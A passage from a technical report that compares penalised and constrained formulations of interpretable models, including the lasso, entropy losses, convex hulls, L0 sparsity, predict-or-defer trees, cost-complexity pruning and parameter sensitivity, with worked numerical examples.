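The optimality conditions explain the table. When the risk is the mean squared error, every feature in a lasso model has a covariance with the model's errors of exactly λ/2 in absolute value, and every feature left out has one of at most λ/2. At λ = 1, the errors of 0.77 × height have a covariance of 0.5 with height and 0.27 with body weight, so the model includes only height. Someone who has solved only the constrained form can use the same conditions to find the matching λ, which is twice the largest absolute covariance between a feature and the errors. *On the performance of algorithms for the minimization of ℓ₁-penalized functionals* (2007) gives this rule on a slightly different scale. It also gives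 the inverse rule, that the budget matching λ is the sum of the absolute coefficients of the solution at λ.

As λ falls, the coefficients change linearly, and their slopes change only when a feature enters or leaves the model. In the table, this happens at λ = 0.188, when body weight enters. *An Equivalence between the Lasso and Support Vector Machines* (2013) points out that features enter and leave in the same order whether the user relaxes the budget or lowers λ.

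Schmelzer and Hastie (2026), in *The Critical Line Algorithm and the Constrained LASSO*, extend the match to lasso problems with additional linear constraints. They connect the lasso to a finance problem in which an investor balances risk against return while a budget caps the total size of the positions. With the right translation between the problems, the constrained portfolios and the penalised regressions trace the same curve, even when both must satisfy the same linear equalities and inequalities. An analyst could therefore forbid a negative coefficient on body weight, to avoid the formula that predicts lower ages for heavier children. Both forms would then end at 1.27 × height, with an error of 0.42.

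Schmelzer and Hastie caution that the two forms match as whole curves of solutions, and that the budget corresponding to a given penalty weight λ depends on the data. *On the best choice of LASSO program given data parameters* (Berk, Plan and Yilmaz, 2020) reports that, for this reason, the solutions can be much more sensitive to the budget than to λ, or the reverse.

The two forms also have to use the same Ω. The lasso matches a limit on the size of the coefficients, not on their number. Analysts often choose it because it removes features, and then describe its result as the best model with that many features. In the example, the best formula with one feature is 1.27 × height. Without the added sign constraint, no λ returns this formula, because the lasso adds body weight once the height coefficient reaches 1.18.

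### An example with a user signal

Zhang and colleagues work out a case in which one can solve both forms by hand. A linear model predicts y from a single feature x, and the user knows the signal u. All three quantities follow a joint normal distribution. Suppose that x and y each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, that their covariance is 0.8, and that x has a variance of 0.64 once u is known. The prediction is wx, so

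R(w) = 1 − 1.6w + w²

Ω(w) = 0.64w²

Here Ω is the variance that remains in the prediction once the user knows u. Without a budget, the best coefficient is w = 0.8, with a risk of 0.36 and an Ω of about 0.41. A budget of 0.16 requires w² ≤ 0.25, so the best permitted coefficient is w = 0.5 and the risk rises to 0.45.

To find the matching weight, minimise 1 − 1.6w + w² + 0.64λw². Its derivative is zero at

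w = 0.8 / (1 + 0.64λ)

which equals 0.5 when λ = 0.9375. The frontier gives the same number. For budgets up to 0.4096 the model uses the whole budget, so w = √t/0.8 and

φ(t) = 1 − 2√t + t/0.64

φ′(t) = −1/√t + 1/0.64

At t = 0.16 the slope is −2.5 + 1.5625 = −0.9375, as the theory requires.

| Budget | w | Risk | Matching λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.6625 | 3.44 |
| 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
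| 0.2304 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 0.4096 or more | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0 |

With a single feature, the model can become more predictable to the user only by making flatter predictions. A model with several features could also rely more on the features that the user's signal already reveals.

Zhang and colleagues applied their formulas to weather records from Nuuksio in Finland, predicting each day's maximum temperature from its minimum. The user signal was the maximum temperature plus random noise. Loosening the budget lowered the empirical risk until w reached its unconstrained value. They computed the models from the same formulas, so the result illustrates the theory but does not test it independently.

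The slope also helps when a user knows the acceptable risk but not the budget that achieves it. If the target risk in the table's example is 0.40, the user can start from the budget of 0.16, where the risk is 0.45, and use the slope to raise the budget by 0.05/0.9375, to 0.213. The risk there is 0.410. A second step, with the new slope, gives a budget of 0.229 and a risk of 0.401, close to the exact budget of 0.2304. *Beyond ℓ₁-norm minimization for sparse signal recovery* (2012) describes a solver called SPGL1 that takes such steps for the lasso, whose frontier is also convex and smooth.

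### Changing the scale of the interpretability loss

In their theory, Zhang and colleagues use conditional entropy as Ω. For this example it is, apart from a constant,

H(w) = ½ log(0.64w²)

with the natural logarithm. The entropy rises whenever the variance 0.64w² rises, so the two measures rank all models identically. A variance budget of 0.16 is the same restriction as an entropy budget of ½ log 0.16, or about −0.92, and both return w = 0.5. (The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative.) As with the rescaled leaf count, the change of scale only relabels the budgets.

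The penalised form is not so indifferent. With entropy as the penalty, the objective is

1 − 1.6w + w² + λ · ½ log(0.64w²)

As w approaches 0, the risk approaches 1 but the logarithm falls without limit. For every positive λ, the total therefore also falls without limit, and the penalised form has no solution. When λ = 0, the penalised form returns w = 0.8. No value of λ makes it return w = 0.5 or any other model that trades some accuracy for explainability.

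The table compares four scales that all rank the models with w ≥ 0 in the same order.

| Interpretability loss | Budget for w = 0.5 | λ for w = 0.5 | Effect of raising λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance squared, 0.41w⁴ | 0.0256 | 2.93 | w approaches 0 |
| Variance, 0.64w² | 0.16 | 0.94 | w approaches 0 |
| Standard deviation, 0.8w | 0.4 | 0.75 | w is exactly 0 from λ = 2 |
| Entropy, ½ log(0.64w²) | −0.92 | none | no solution at any λ > 0 |

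The first three losses are convex in w, so the converse theorem applies and each has a matching weight. The scale still affects what the penalised form can do. The variance penalty works like ridge regression and never removes the feature, but the standard deviation penalty works like the lasso and does. The entropy is not convex. On that scale the frontier flattens towards a risk of 1 as the budget goes to minus infinity, so any downward-sloping line eventually rises above it. The best lower bound therefore comes from λ = 0 and equals 0.36. The true value is 0.45, so the duality gap is 0.09, compared with zero on the variance scale.

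A solver could easily hide this problem. At λ = 0.3 the entropy-penalised objective has a local minimum at w = 0.5, where the total is 0.18. A program that starts from w = 0.8 and moves downhill would stop there and report w = 0.5 as the answer. But the total is −0.46 at w = 0.01, and lower still for smaller coefficients. No value of λ makes a coefficient below 0.4 even a local minimum.

Zhang and colleagues consider such a change of scale irrelevant because the user chooses the weight from data anyway. This is true of switching between the variance and the standard deviation, but not between the variance and the entropy, because the objective with the entropy has no minimum at any weight. Their algorithm for linear regression replaces the entropy with the estimated variance. They present this as a convenience, but the penalised form works because the estimated variance is convex.

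Boyd and colleagues point out that equivalent versions of a problem can have very different duals. One safe rule is to rescale a convex loss only by convex, increasing functions, such as squaring a variance, because the result is always convex. Taking a square root or a logarithm requires a separate check.

For yes/no predictions, entropy cannot fall below 0 bits, so the objective cannot decrease without limit in the same way. It is still not convex, because a classifier that flags every tweet and one that flags none both have an entropy of 0 bits, while one that chooses between these two answers with equal probability for each tweet has an entropy of 1 bit.

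## When the penalised form misses models

Decision trees, rule lists (ordered lists of if–then rules) and linear models with few features are discrete. A tree can have four or five leaves, for example, but no number in between. The frontier of such a class is a set of separate points, which need not lie on a convex curve. If a point lies above the line segment between two others, as tree D does among the five invented trees, the penalised form cannot select it at any weight.

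### The lower convex hull

We can plot each model as a point, with its interpretability loss on the horizontal axis and its risk on the vertical axis. The *lower convex hull* is the highest convex curve that lies on or below these points, like a string pulled taut underneath them. It consists of straight segments that meet at corners, and every corner is a model. For the five trees, the hull runs from A to B to E. Tree D, which has eight leaves, has a risk of 0.20, above the hull's height of 0.17 at eight leaves.

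Schwartz and colleagues use a *supporting line*, which touches the hull from below without crossing it, to show that every penalised solution lies on the hull. For any weight λ, the argument runs as follows:

1. Models with the same total, R + λ · Ω, lie on a line with slope −λ, and a smaller total gives a parallel line further down.
2. Lower this line until it cannot go further and still touch a model. The models it touches have the lowest total, so they are the penalised solutions, and no model lies below the line.
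3. If two points are on or above a straight line, so is any weighted average of them. Every point on the hull is a weighted average of two models, so the whole hull is on or above the line.
4. A penalised solution is on the line. If it were above the hull, the hull would pass below the line at that point, which step 3 rules out.

Tree D has eight leaves and a risk of 0.20, while trees B and E average eight leaves and a risk of 0.17. At any weight, the average of B's and E's totals is therefore 0.03 lower than D's total, so at least one of them has a lower total than D, and D is never a solution. Conversely, every corner on the downward-sloping part of the hull is a solution at some weight.

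### An example with seven points

To see how much accuracy this can cost, Schwartz and colleagues searched all datasets of seven points with two yes/no features for the one where the penalised form does worst. They found this one:

| x₁ | x₂ | Number of points | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The models are trees with a single split, and each of the two leaves either predicts its most common label or defers to a black box that is always right. If the tree splits on x₁, the leaf for x₁ = 0 receives three points and gets one wrong when it predicts. The leaf for x₁ = 1 receives two points of each label, so it gets two wrong whichever label it predicts. Splitting on x₂ gives the same numbers. That leaves four options, all of them on the frontier:

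| Leaves that defer | Inputs deferred | Errors | Errors + λ × inputs deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| x₁ = 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 + 3λ |
| x₁ = 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 + 4λ |
| both | 7 | 0 | 7λ |

The tree with three deferrals beats the tree with none only if λ is below 1/3, and it beats the tree with four only if λ is above 1. No weight satisfies both conditions. (Dividing errors and deferrals by seven, to turn them into shares, leaves these weights unchanged.)

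Suppose the user allows at most three deferrals. The constrained form returns the tree with two errors. The only penalised solution within the budget is the tree that never defers, which makes three errors. The difference of one error in seven cases is about 14 percentage points of accuracy.

Larger datasets with the same structure have a larger gap. For any k of 2 or more, put k − 1 points in the first row of the dataset and k in each of the others, for a total of 4k − 1. The frontier then consists of the pairs (0, 2k − 1), (2k − 1, k), (2k, k − 1) and (4k − 1, 0), with deferrals first and errors second. At a budget of 2k − 1 deferrals, the constrained form makes k errors and the best penalised solution makes 2k − 1. The difference in risk is

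(k − 1) / (4k − 1)

which approaches 1/4 as k grows. With k = 25 there are 99 points, and the two forms make 25 and 49 errors.

The loss is this large only because the budget is 49 deferrals. With a budget of 50, the penalised form would offer a tree with 24 errors. The example also depends on limiting the tree to a single split. The label is 1 exactly when x₁ = x₂, so a tree with a second level of splits classifies every point correctly without deferring, and the frontier shrinks to that one tree. Schwartz and colleagues report that on many randomly generated datasets the loss seemed much smaller, or was zero.

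The duality gap, which is the height of the constrained solution above the hull, is a poor measure of this loss. Throughout the family the gap is half an error, which shrinks towards zero as a share of the data while the loss grows towards 25 points. For tree D, the gap is larger than the loss. The gap is 0.03, while a user with a budget of eight leaves who settles for tree B loses 0.02.

A more useful figure is the error of the best penalised solution within the budget minus the hull's error at the budget. No model within the budget can have a lower error than the hull does there, so this difference is the most the user can lose by using the penalised form. In the seven-point example it is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 errors, while the actual loss is 1. With a budget of eight leaves it is 0.22 − 0.17 = 0.05. The user can calculate the difference from the penalised solutions alone, and if it is small there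 is no need to solve the constrained form.

### Limiting the number of features

For linear models, a penalty on the number of nonzero coefficients, often called the *L0 norm*, can miss solutions, depending on how the features work together.

If the features are uncorrelated, each one removes a fixed amount of error, regardless of which others the model uses. The best model with K features uses the K that remove the most error. Each additional feature therefore helps no more than the one before, so the frontier is convex. Nikolova (2013), in *Description of the minimizers of least squares regularized with ℓ0-norm*, shows that in the simplest such case the penalised solution keeps a coefficient if its square exceeds the weight and otherwise sets it to zero. Lowering the weight then adds features one at a time, except when there are ties.

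Correlated features can have increasing returns. Suppose a model predicts a household's savings, which equal its income minus its spending. Income and spending each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9, so savings have a variance of 0.2. Either feature alone reduces the mean squared error only from 0.2 to 0.19, but both reduce it to zero. A one-feature model beats the empty model only if λ is below 0.01, and beats the full model only if λ is above 0.19, so no value of λ selects it.

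Correlation does not always have this effect. In the child's age example, height and body weight also have a correlation of 0.9, but the first feature added reduces the error by 1.62 and the second by only 0.17. A per-feature penalty λ anywhere between those values selects 1.27 × height, which no lasso penalty could select.

The literature on the L0 norm studies two constrained problems. One is to minimise the error using at most K features, which this report calls the constrained form. The other is to find the fewest features that keep the fitting error below a chosen level. Engineers use the second when they know roughly how noisy their measurements are. Nikolova compares both with the penalised form and warns that neither is equivalent to it in general, because none of the three problems is convex.

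For a cap on the count, Nikolova (2016), in *Relationship between the optimal solutions of least squares regularized with L0-norm*, proves that the penalised and constrained forms are always at least partially equivalent. At all but a limited number of critical weights, the penalised solutions are exactly the best models of some size. At a critical weight, the best models of two different sizes tie. However, the best models of some sizes may not be penalised solutions at any weight. The equivalence is nearly complete when there are as many critical weights as sizes. Checking this requires solving the constrained form first, because the critical weights are calculated from the lowest error at every size.

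Zhang and Li (2016), in *On Optimal Solutions of the Constrained ℓ0 Regularization and Its Penalty Problem*, study a cap on the fitting error and show that the two problems may have no solution in common. In their example there are four measurements and five candidate features. The true signal uses two of the features, each with a coefficient of 1, and noise distorts the measurements. They measure the error by the square root of the sum of squared residuals. For the true signal this is 3.57, so they set the cap at 3.6. An exhaustive search gives the lowest error for each number of features, and the last two columns follow from it:

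| Features | Lowest error | Half the squared error | Reduction from the last feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.21 | 224.94 | – |
| 1 | 4.05 | 8.20 | 216.74 |
| 2 | 3.34 | 5.57 | 2.64 |
| 3 | 1.45 | 1.05 | 4.52 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.05 |

Two features are the fewest that meet the cap, and the true signal is one of the solutions. The usual penalised form minimises half the squared error plus λ for each feature. (Zhang and Li attach the weight to the error instead, which gives the same solutions after rescaling.) No λ gives two features, because the third feature reduces the error more than the second does, so λ would have to be both below 2.64 and above 4.52. As λ falls, the penalised solution goes directly from one feature to three.

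A program that searches only locally might still stop at the best model with two features, because the least-squares fit on any subset of the features is a local minimum of the penalised objective for every value of λ (Nikolova, 2013). This would happen by luck, and the user could not make it happen by changing λ.

Even when the sizes match, a cap on the fitting error leaves more freedom than a penalty. Any model that meets the cap with the fewest possible features is a solution, however close its error is to the cap. For squared error and a cap that rules out the empty model, Zhang and Li prove that there are infinitely many such models unless one of the lowest errors in the table equals the cap exactly. The penalised form has a finite number of solutions, and each is a best fit for its size.

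The constrained and penalised problems are certain to match in one case, when some model fits the data perfectly and the cap is zero. Both then return the sparsest perfect fit once λ is small enough, because that model is the low-error end of the frontier and an end of the frontier is always a corner of the hull.

Zhang and Li use the same fact to repair the penalised form. They replace the usual error term with one that is zero up to the cap and positive beyond it, such as half the square of the excess. Every model that meets the cap then has an error term of zero, and the one with the fewest features becomes the end of a new frontier. In their example, the best one-feature model exceeds the cap by 0.45, so its error term is 0.10, and any λ below 0.10 now returns a two-feature model.

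A similar change works for a budget on interpretability. Charge only for the excess over the budget, by minimising

R(f) + λ · max(Ω(f) − t, 0)

With a budget of three deferrals, the totals in the seven-point example become 3, 2, 1 + λ and 4λ, so any λ above 1 selects the tree with two errors. But the new penalty removes much of what makes the penalised form easy to solve. An algorithm using the ordinary penalty can decide separately for each leaf of a fixed tree whether to defer, whereas under the new penalty the right choice for a leaf depends on how much of the budget the other leaves have used.

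All these results compare exact solutions, which may be infeasible to compute for large problems. *Worst-Case Hardness of Approximation for Sparse Optimization with L0 Norm* (2016) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even an approximate solution within certain error bounds, whether the L0 norm is a penalty or a constraint. The paper also shows that it is hard to distinguish the best model with K features from the best with K + 1. If a sweep over weights seems to skip a size, the cause may therefore be a solver failure rather than a bulge in the frontier.

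### Choosing between two models at random

A user can reach any point on the hull by choosing at random between the models at the two nearest corners. In the seven-point example, suppose the leaf for x₁ = 0 always predicts and the leaf for x₁ = 1 defers each input with probability 3/4. This amounts to using the tree with four deferrals three-quarters of the time and the tree with none otherwise. On average, the randomised model defers three inputs and makes 1.5 errors, while the best single tree within the budget makes two. The difference of half an error is the duality gap.

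The mixture meets the budget only on average. With a separate draw for each input, there is a 32% chance (0.75⁴) that all four inputs in the second leaf go to the black box, which exceeds the limit of three. A single draw for the whole dataset exceeds the limit 75% of the time.

This may not matter much for a budget on uncoverage, because the fluctuations shrink relative to the number of inputs as that number grows. Among 10,000 inputs drawn from the same distribution, the expected number of deferrals would be about 4,286, with a standard deviation of about 50. A hospital that wants the black box to handle no more than 43% of its patients could probably accept that.

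The average number of leaves is of little use when the budget is on leaves. Using trees B and E half the time each gives an average of eight leaves and a risk of 0.17, which looks better than tree D. But each prediction comes from a tree with either four leaves or twelve, and a reader who wants to follow every prediction has to learn both trees.

Randomising also weakens the explanation. Schwartz and colleagues want explanations to be *sufficient*, meaning that inputs with the same explanation receive the same prediction. In an ordinary predict-or-defer tree, two patients who reach the same predicting leaf get the same answer for the same reason. With random deferral, one may get the tree's answer and the other the black box's, for no reason that can be found in their records.

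### The loss on real data

Schwartz and colleagues measured how much accuracy the penalised form loses on 13 public datasets of 270 to 41,188 rows. They grew a tree with CART, then chose which of its leaves should defer to the black box in two ways. The first method solved the constrained form exactly at each budget. The second used the penalised rule, which defers on a leaf when the black box's error rate there, plus λ, is below the error rate of the leaf's own prediction. Both methods used the same tree, so the choice of leaves was the only difference.

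To compare the methods, the researchers took the best accuracy each one achieved at or above a given level of coverage and averaged it over all levels from 0 to 100%. The table gives the exact method's advantage in percentage points, averaged over the datasets and ten random seeds, with one standard error across datasets.

| Depth of tree | Training data | Held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.265 ± 0.088 | 0.268 ± 0.086 |
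| 3 | 0.188 ± 0.081 | 0.159 ± 0.072 |
| 4 | 0.145 ± 0.059 | 0.177 ± 0.055 |
| 5 | 0.105 ± 0.041 | 0.118 ± 0.034 |
| 6 | 0.069 ± 0.024 | 0.086 ± 0.022 |

The exact method always does at least as well on the training data, because it finds the best choice of leaves at every budget. Its advantage carries over to held-out data, so it is not just overfitting. But the advantage is small, at less than a third of a point even for the shallowest trees.

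The loss probably shrinks with depth because the leaves get smaller. As λ falls, the penalised rule adds leaves to the deferred set in order of how many errors each removes per input. Ties aside, its loss at any budget is at most the number of errors that the next leaf in this order would remove. With yes/no labels, a leaf that predicts its most common label gets at most half its inputs wrong, so on the training data the loss is at most half of that leaf's share of the inputs. In the worst-case family, one leaf holds about half the data and gets half of it wrong, which gives the limit of 25 points. If no leaf holds more than 4% of the data, the loss cannot exceed 2 points at any budget.

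The measured loss of 0.27 percentage points is an average over all budgets, whereas the worst case of 25 is the loss at a single budget. In the worst-case family, the two forms differ only over a range of budgets one input wide. Averaged in the same way as the experiment, the loss is (k − 1)/(4k − 1)², which is 2 percentage points for the seven-point dataset and 0.24 for the 99-point dataset. The 0.24 figure is close to the measured value for trees of depth 2, although the 99-point dataset loses 24 percentage points at one budget. The experiment therefore shows that the penalised form loses little accuracy on average over all budgets, but it does not rule out a large loss at the particular budget that a regulator or a hospital has fixed.

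Penalised solutions can be far apart in coverage. In another experiment, Schwartz and colleagues used 958 finished tic-tac-toe boards, where the task is to tell whether X has won, and ran an exact search over whole trees at 20 weights. When they required a coverage of at least 50%, the selected model covered 53% of the held-out boards, and the combined system had an accuracy of 95.8%. When they required at least 75%, the selected model covered 94% and accuracy fell to 86.5%. A model between these two would have suited the second requirement better. A tree grown by CART and then converted, for example, covered 84% of the boards with an accuracy of 95.1%. The hull may not be the only reason for the jump in coverage, because 20 weights can miss some of the corners and the objective also penalised each leaf by 0.01, which counts against larger trees.

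In the comparison on 13 datasets, CART had already fixed the splits, so the results also don't show how much the penalised form misses when it has to choose the splits as well as the deferring leaves. Schwartz and colleagues conclude that the penalised form is a reasonable choice when the constrained form takes too much computation to solve. This is rarely the case for a tree that already exists, since it usually has few enough leaves for standard software to find the exact answer. A user with such a tree and a fixed limit on deferrals may as well use the constrained form and get the extra accuracy.

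## How the weight relates to the budget

A budget lets the user limit the size of the model directly. In the penalised form, the size that a given weight produces depends on the data, so a user who has a size in mind has to guess the weight.

### The price of a leaf

Suppose the best trees with one to five leaves make the following numbers of errors on 100 training cases, and the weight is measured in errors per leaf.

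| Leaves | Errors | Errors removed by the last leaf | Weights that select this tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | – | above 15 |
| 2 | 25 | 15 | 6.5 to 15 |
| 3 | 22 | 3 | none |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 1 to 6.5 |
| 5 | 11 | 1 | below 1 |

At a weight of 5, the totals are 45, 35, 37, 32 and 36, so the penalised form returns the four-leaf tree. It returns the same tree at weights of 2 and 6, and the two-leaf tree at 7. The size changes in steps, and the penalised form never returns the three-leaf tree because that tree lies above the lower convex hull.

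With a weight of λ = 5, the penalised form can select a tree in which one leaf removes fewer than five errors. The third leaf removes only three, but the third and fourth together remove 13, which exceeds their combined penalty of 10. An algorithm that added one leaf at a time and stopped at the first that removed fewer than five errors would stop at two leaves. The penalised form compares whole trees. If it returns a tree with K leaves, any tree with K − j leaves makes at least jλ more errors, and any tree with K + j leaves makes at most jλ fewer.

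*Cost-complexity pruning*, which Breiman and colleagues introduced with CART in 1984, applies this price to the subtrees of one large tree. The algorithm calculates a break-even price for every branch node:

(errors added by turning the node into a leaf) / (number of leaves this removes)

Each internal node of a decision tree has a threshold weight, above which the branch below the node adds more to the penalty than it removes from the training loss. *Post pruning decision trees with cost complexity pruning*, a tutorial for the Python library scikit-learn, calls the node with the lowest threshold the "weakest link". The algorithm prunes there first, recalculates the thresholds and repeats.

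Suppose that all five trees above come from pruning the one with five leaves. The root's split reduces the errors from 40 to 25. On one side of the root, a second split and a third one below it reduce them to 22 and then 12. On the other side, a single split removes one more error. That last split is the weakest link, with a break-even price of 1. Once it has gone, these nodes remain:

| Node turned into a leaf | Errors added | Leaves removed | Break-even price |
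|---|---|---|---|
| Third split | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Second split, with the third below it | 13 | 2 | 6.5 |
| Root | 28 | 3 | 9.3 |

The second split is now the weakest link, so the algorithm removes two splits at once and goes directly from four leaves to two. It removes the root split last, at a weight of 15. The weights 1, 6.5 and 15 are the same thresholds as in the first table.

Pruning can only choose among subtrees of the tree it starts with. GOSDT, which Lin and colleagues present in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020), uses the same kind of penalty but searches all possible trees. In the pseudo-code of a follow-up, *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021), the lower bound on a tree's total always includes one λ, since even a tree without splits has one leaf. This first λ is the same for every tree, so the penalty affects the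 choice only through the extra leaves.

This puts a ceiling on the size before anyone has seen the data. The one-leaf tree is always available, so a tree with K leaves can win only if its K − 1 extra leaves cost no more than the errors of the one-leaf tree:

(K − 1) · λ ≤ Rₙ(one leaf)

With yes/no labels, a one-leaf tree is wrong on at most half the cases, so adding a weight of 0.01 per leaf to the error rate limits the tree to 51 leaves. But this limit is too loose to replace a budget. Guaranteeing at most five leaves on any such dataset requires a weight above 0.1, which is more than ten errors per leaf in the example. The penalised form then returns a tree with at most two leaves and at least 25 errors, although a budget of five leaves would have allowed a tree with 11 errors.

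### Why the same weight gives different sizes

Suppose a second hospital has 100 cases on which the best trees with one to five leaves make 40, 34, 30, 27 and 25 errors. A weight of 5 selected a tree with four leaves at the first hospital, but here it selects one with two. A budget of four leaves selects a four-leaf tree at both hospitals, with 12 errors at the first and 27 at the second. Fixing the weight keeps constant the number of errors an extra leaf must remove and lets the tree's size vary, while fixing the budget does the opposite.

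The size also depends on whether the objective adds up the errors or averages them. If the first hospital collects 1,000 cases and the error rates stay the same, the trees make 400, 250, 220, 120 and 110 errors. A weight of 5 errors per leaf now selects five leaves, since the fifth removes ten errors. With an averaged loss, the original weight is 0.05, and it still selects four leaves. The lasso has the same problem. For 100 cases, a penalty weight of 0.1 with the mean squared error is equivalent to a weight of 5 with half the sum of squared errors, and software and papers use both versions.

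Pruning programs also differ in the loss they use. The scikit-learn tutorial uses the total impurity of the leaves instead of their errors. A common measure is Gini impurity, which for yes/no labels is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of positive cases in a leaf. Suppose a node has 100 cases, 20 of them positive, and a split divides it into two halves with 15 and 5 positives. Both halves still predict "no", so the number of errors remains 20, but the average Gini impurity falls from 0.32 to 0.30. At a weight of 0.01, pruning by impurity keeps this split and pruning by errors removes it. The split may be worth keeping if users want to know that one group has a risk of 30% and the other 10%, but when the loss is impurity, they can no longer read from the weight how many errors a leaf must prevent.

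Algorithms are also harder to compare because a given weight does not always correspond to the same budget. When Lin and colleagues timed GOSDT against four other programs, they set a weight or a maximum depth of 5, so the programs were not necessarily searching for trees of the same size.

With two penalties, changing one weight also changes what the other buys. Schwartz and colleagues train some of their predict-or-defer trees by minimising

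Rₙ + λ · (share of inputs deferred) + γ · (number of leaves)

In the experiments, γ is 0.01. An extra leaf is therefore penalised as much as deferring 10% of the inputs when λ = 0.1, but only as much as deferring 2% when λ = 0.5. Raising λ to get more coverage thus also lowers the penalty on leaves relative to deferral, and may produce a larger tree.

### A small price inside hard limits

Ustun and Rudin combine a price with hard limits in their methods for building medical scoring systems, in which a clinician adds up a few whole numbers of points by hand. Their first method is *SLIM*, short for supersparse linear integer model. The survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) gives its objective, which in words is to minimise

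(share of cases misclassified) + λ₀ · (number of nonzero coefficients) + λ₁ · (sum of their absolute values)

subject to every coefficient being a whole number within set limits, such as −5 and 5. No gain in accuracy can buy a coefficient of 6 or 2.5. The number of features is open to negotiation: at λ₀ = 0.01, each has to earn its place by correcting about one case in a hundred. The weight λ₁ can be tiny. Doubling every coefficient leaves all the predictions unchanged, because only the sign of the total matters, so even a tiny λ₁ makes the method prefer 1 and 2 points to 2 and 4.

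λ₀ can also be small enough never to cost any accuracy. With n cases, the error rate moves in steps of 1/n. If there are p features and λ₀ is below 1/(np), the penalty for using all of them is smaller than the cost of one error. Leaving aside λ₁, SLIM then returns the most accurate permitted model and uses the penalty only to choose the smallest among equally accurate ones. With 1,000 cases and 20 features, any λ₀ below 0.00005 has this effect.

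Ustun and Rudin's later method, RiskSLIM, estimates probabilities. In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016), they replace the error rate with the logistic loss, which is large for confident predictions that turn out wrong. If L(k) is the lowest logistic loss of any permitted model with at most k features, RiskSLIM minimises

L(k) + C₀ · k

A small enough C₀ again selects the smallest of the most accurate permitted models. However, the logistic loss does not change in fixed steps, and finding how small C₀ must be is as hard as solving the original problem. In practice one can pick a very small value, since all values below the threshold give equally good results.

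When hard limits and a weight are combined in this way, the limits express what the user requires and the weight only breaks ties. The combination can also select models that no weight selects by itself. In the five-tree example, a limit of three leaves with any weight below 3 returns the tree with three leaves and 22 errors.

### Twenty weights on real data

Schwartz and colleagues ran the tic-tac-toe experiment, where the selected tree's coverage jumped from 53% to 94%, as one of a series that used the same 20 weights between 0 and 0.5. (Above 0.5, deferring never helps on a yes/no task.) For each task, they selected the tree with the best training accuracy among those that covered at least 25%, 50% or 75% of the training data. The table gives the selected trees' coverage on held-out data and includes only trees found by the researchers' exact search program.

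| Task | At least 25% required | At least 50% required | At least 75% required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting forged banknotes | 79.4% | 79.4% | 79.4% |
| Predicting a US congressman's party from his votes | 58.0% | 58.0% | 85.5% |
| Detecting spam | 30.5% | 52.8% | 75.5% |
| Diagnosing heart disease | 20.4% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Predicting the recurrence of breast cancer | 17.4% | 60.5% | 87.2% |

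On the 1,372-note banknote data, all three requirements lead to the same tree. A user willing to let the black box handle three-quarters of the notes gets a tree that sends it only a fifth. This does little harm, because the combined system is right on 87.6% of the held-out notes and the black box alone on 87.9%. The researchers had reduced each note's four measurements to whether they were above or below the median. The black box used the same four yes/no features, so it had little to add to the tree.

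In the spam data, the 20 weights include one that gives coverage close to each requirement, and accuracy falls from 93.6% to 90.6% and then 83.9% as the required coverage rises. In the heart disease data, however, raising the requirement from 25% to 50% increases coverage from 20.4% to 87.0% and reduces accuracy from 83.3% to 74.1%. These accuracies are uncertain by several points because only 54 patients were held out, but no tree in this set covers about half the patients.

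### When the parameter is slightly wrong

A weight or budget that is ideal for one sample is usually a little off for the next. Berk, Plan and Yılmaz (2018), in *Sensitivity of ℓ1 minimization to parameter choice*, studied how much this matters for three versions of the lasso. Two are the constrained and penalised forms, and the third minimises the sum of the absolute coefficients subject to a cap on the fitting error. The task is to recover a known signal from noisy measurements, and the error is the squared distance between the recovered signal and the true one. In their simulations, small mistakes in the budget could be disastrous:

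| Signal | Noise (standard deviation) | Parameter | Mistake | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test image for medical scanners | 0.002 | budget | 2.73% | 151,000-fold |
| Same image | 0.002 | weight or error cap | similar | at most 1,000-fold |
| Photograph of a mandrill | 0.00001 | budget | 1.38% | 469,000-fold |
| Same photograph | 1 | budget | similar | at most 3-fold |

The scanner image has 6,418 coefficients, of which 416 are nonzero, and the researchers recovered them from 3,110 random combinations. The photograph has 786,432 values, nearly all nonzero, and they measured each one directly. Comparing the photograph's two noise levels shows that the budget is fragile mainly when there is little noise.

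The right budget depends on the size of the signal, whereas the right weight depends on the size of the noise, so a small percentage error in the budget can do much more harm than the same error in the weight. Suppose that a single coefficient has a true value of 100 and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. With the correct budget of 100, the squared error averages no more than 0.0001. With a budget of 97, the estimate cannot exceed 97, so the squared error is at least 9, or 90,000 times as large. If the weight is 0.04, a 3% error in it moves the estimate by only 0.0012. A budget that is too large also causes errors because it no longer restricts the model. When the true value of many coefficients is zero, the noise in all of them remains.

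The example also shows that a huge multiple can still leave a small error, since an estimate of 97 instead of 100 may be usable. The figure for the scanner image also needs some caution. Berk and colleagues report that the same shift in the budget lowered the peak signal-to-noise ratio by about 30 decibels, equivalent to a 1,000-fold rise in squared error. The size of the effect evidently depends on how one averages and smooths the results, though either figure is large.

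The penalised form is more sensitive to a weight that is too small than to one that is too large. Too small a weight lets noise into all the coefficients that should be zero, and the resulting error adds up when there are very many of them. Using an exact formula for the limit of no noise, Berk and colleagues calculate that halving the best weight increases the error at least 10⁹-fold when there are 10¹⁵ coefficients. Few datasets are anywhere near that size. In their 2020 paper, they simulated a signal with 10,000 coefficients, one of them nonzero, and found that doubling the best weight did less harm than halving it. Above the best weight, the error grew roughly with the square of the weight, so doubling the weight roughly quadrupled the error.

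The version with a cap on the fitting error did worst when the signal was very sparse. With ten million coefficients and only one nonzero, its average error at its best setting was about 82 times that of the other versions at theirs.

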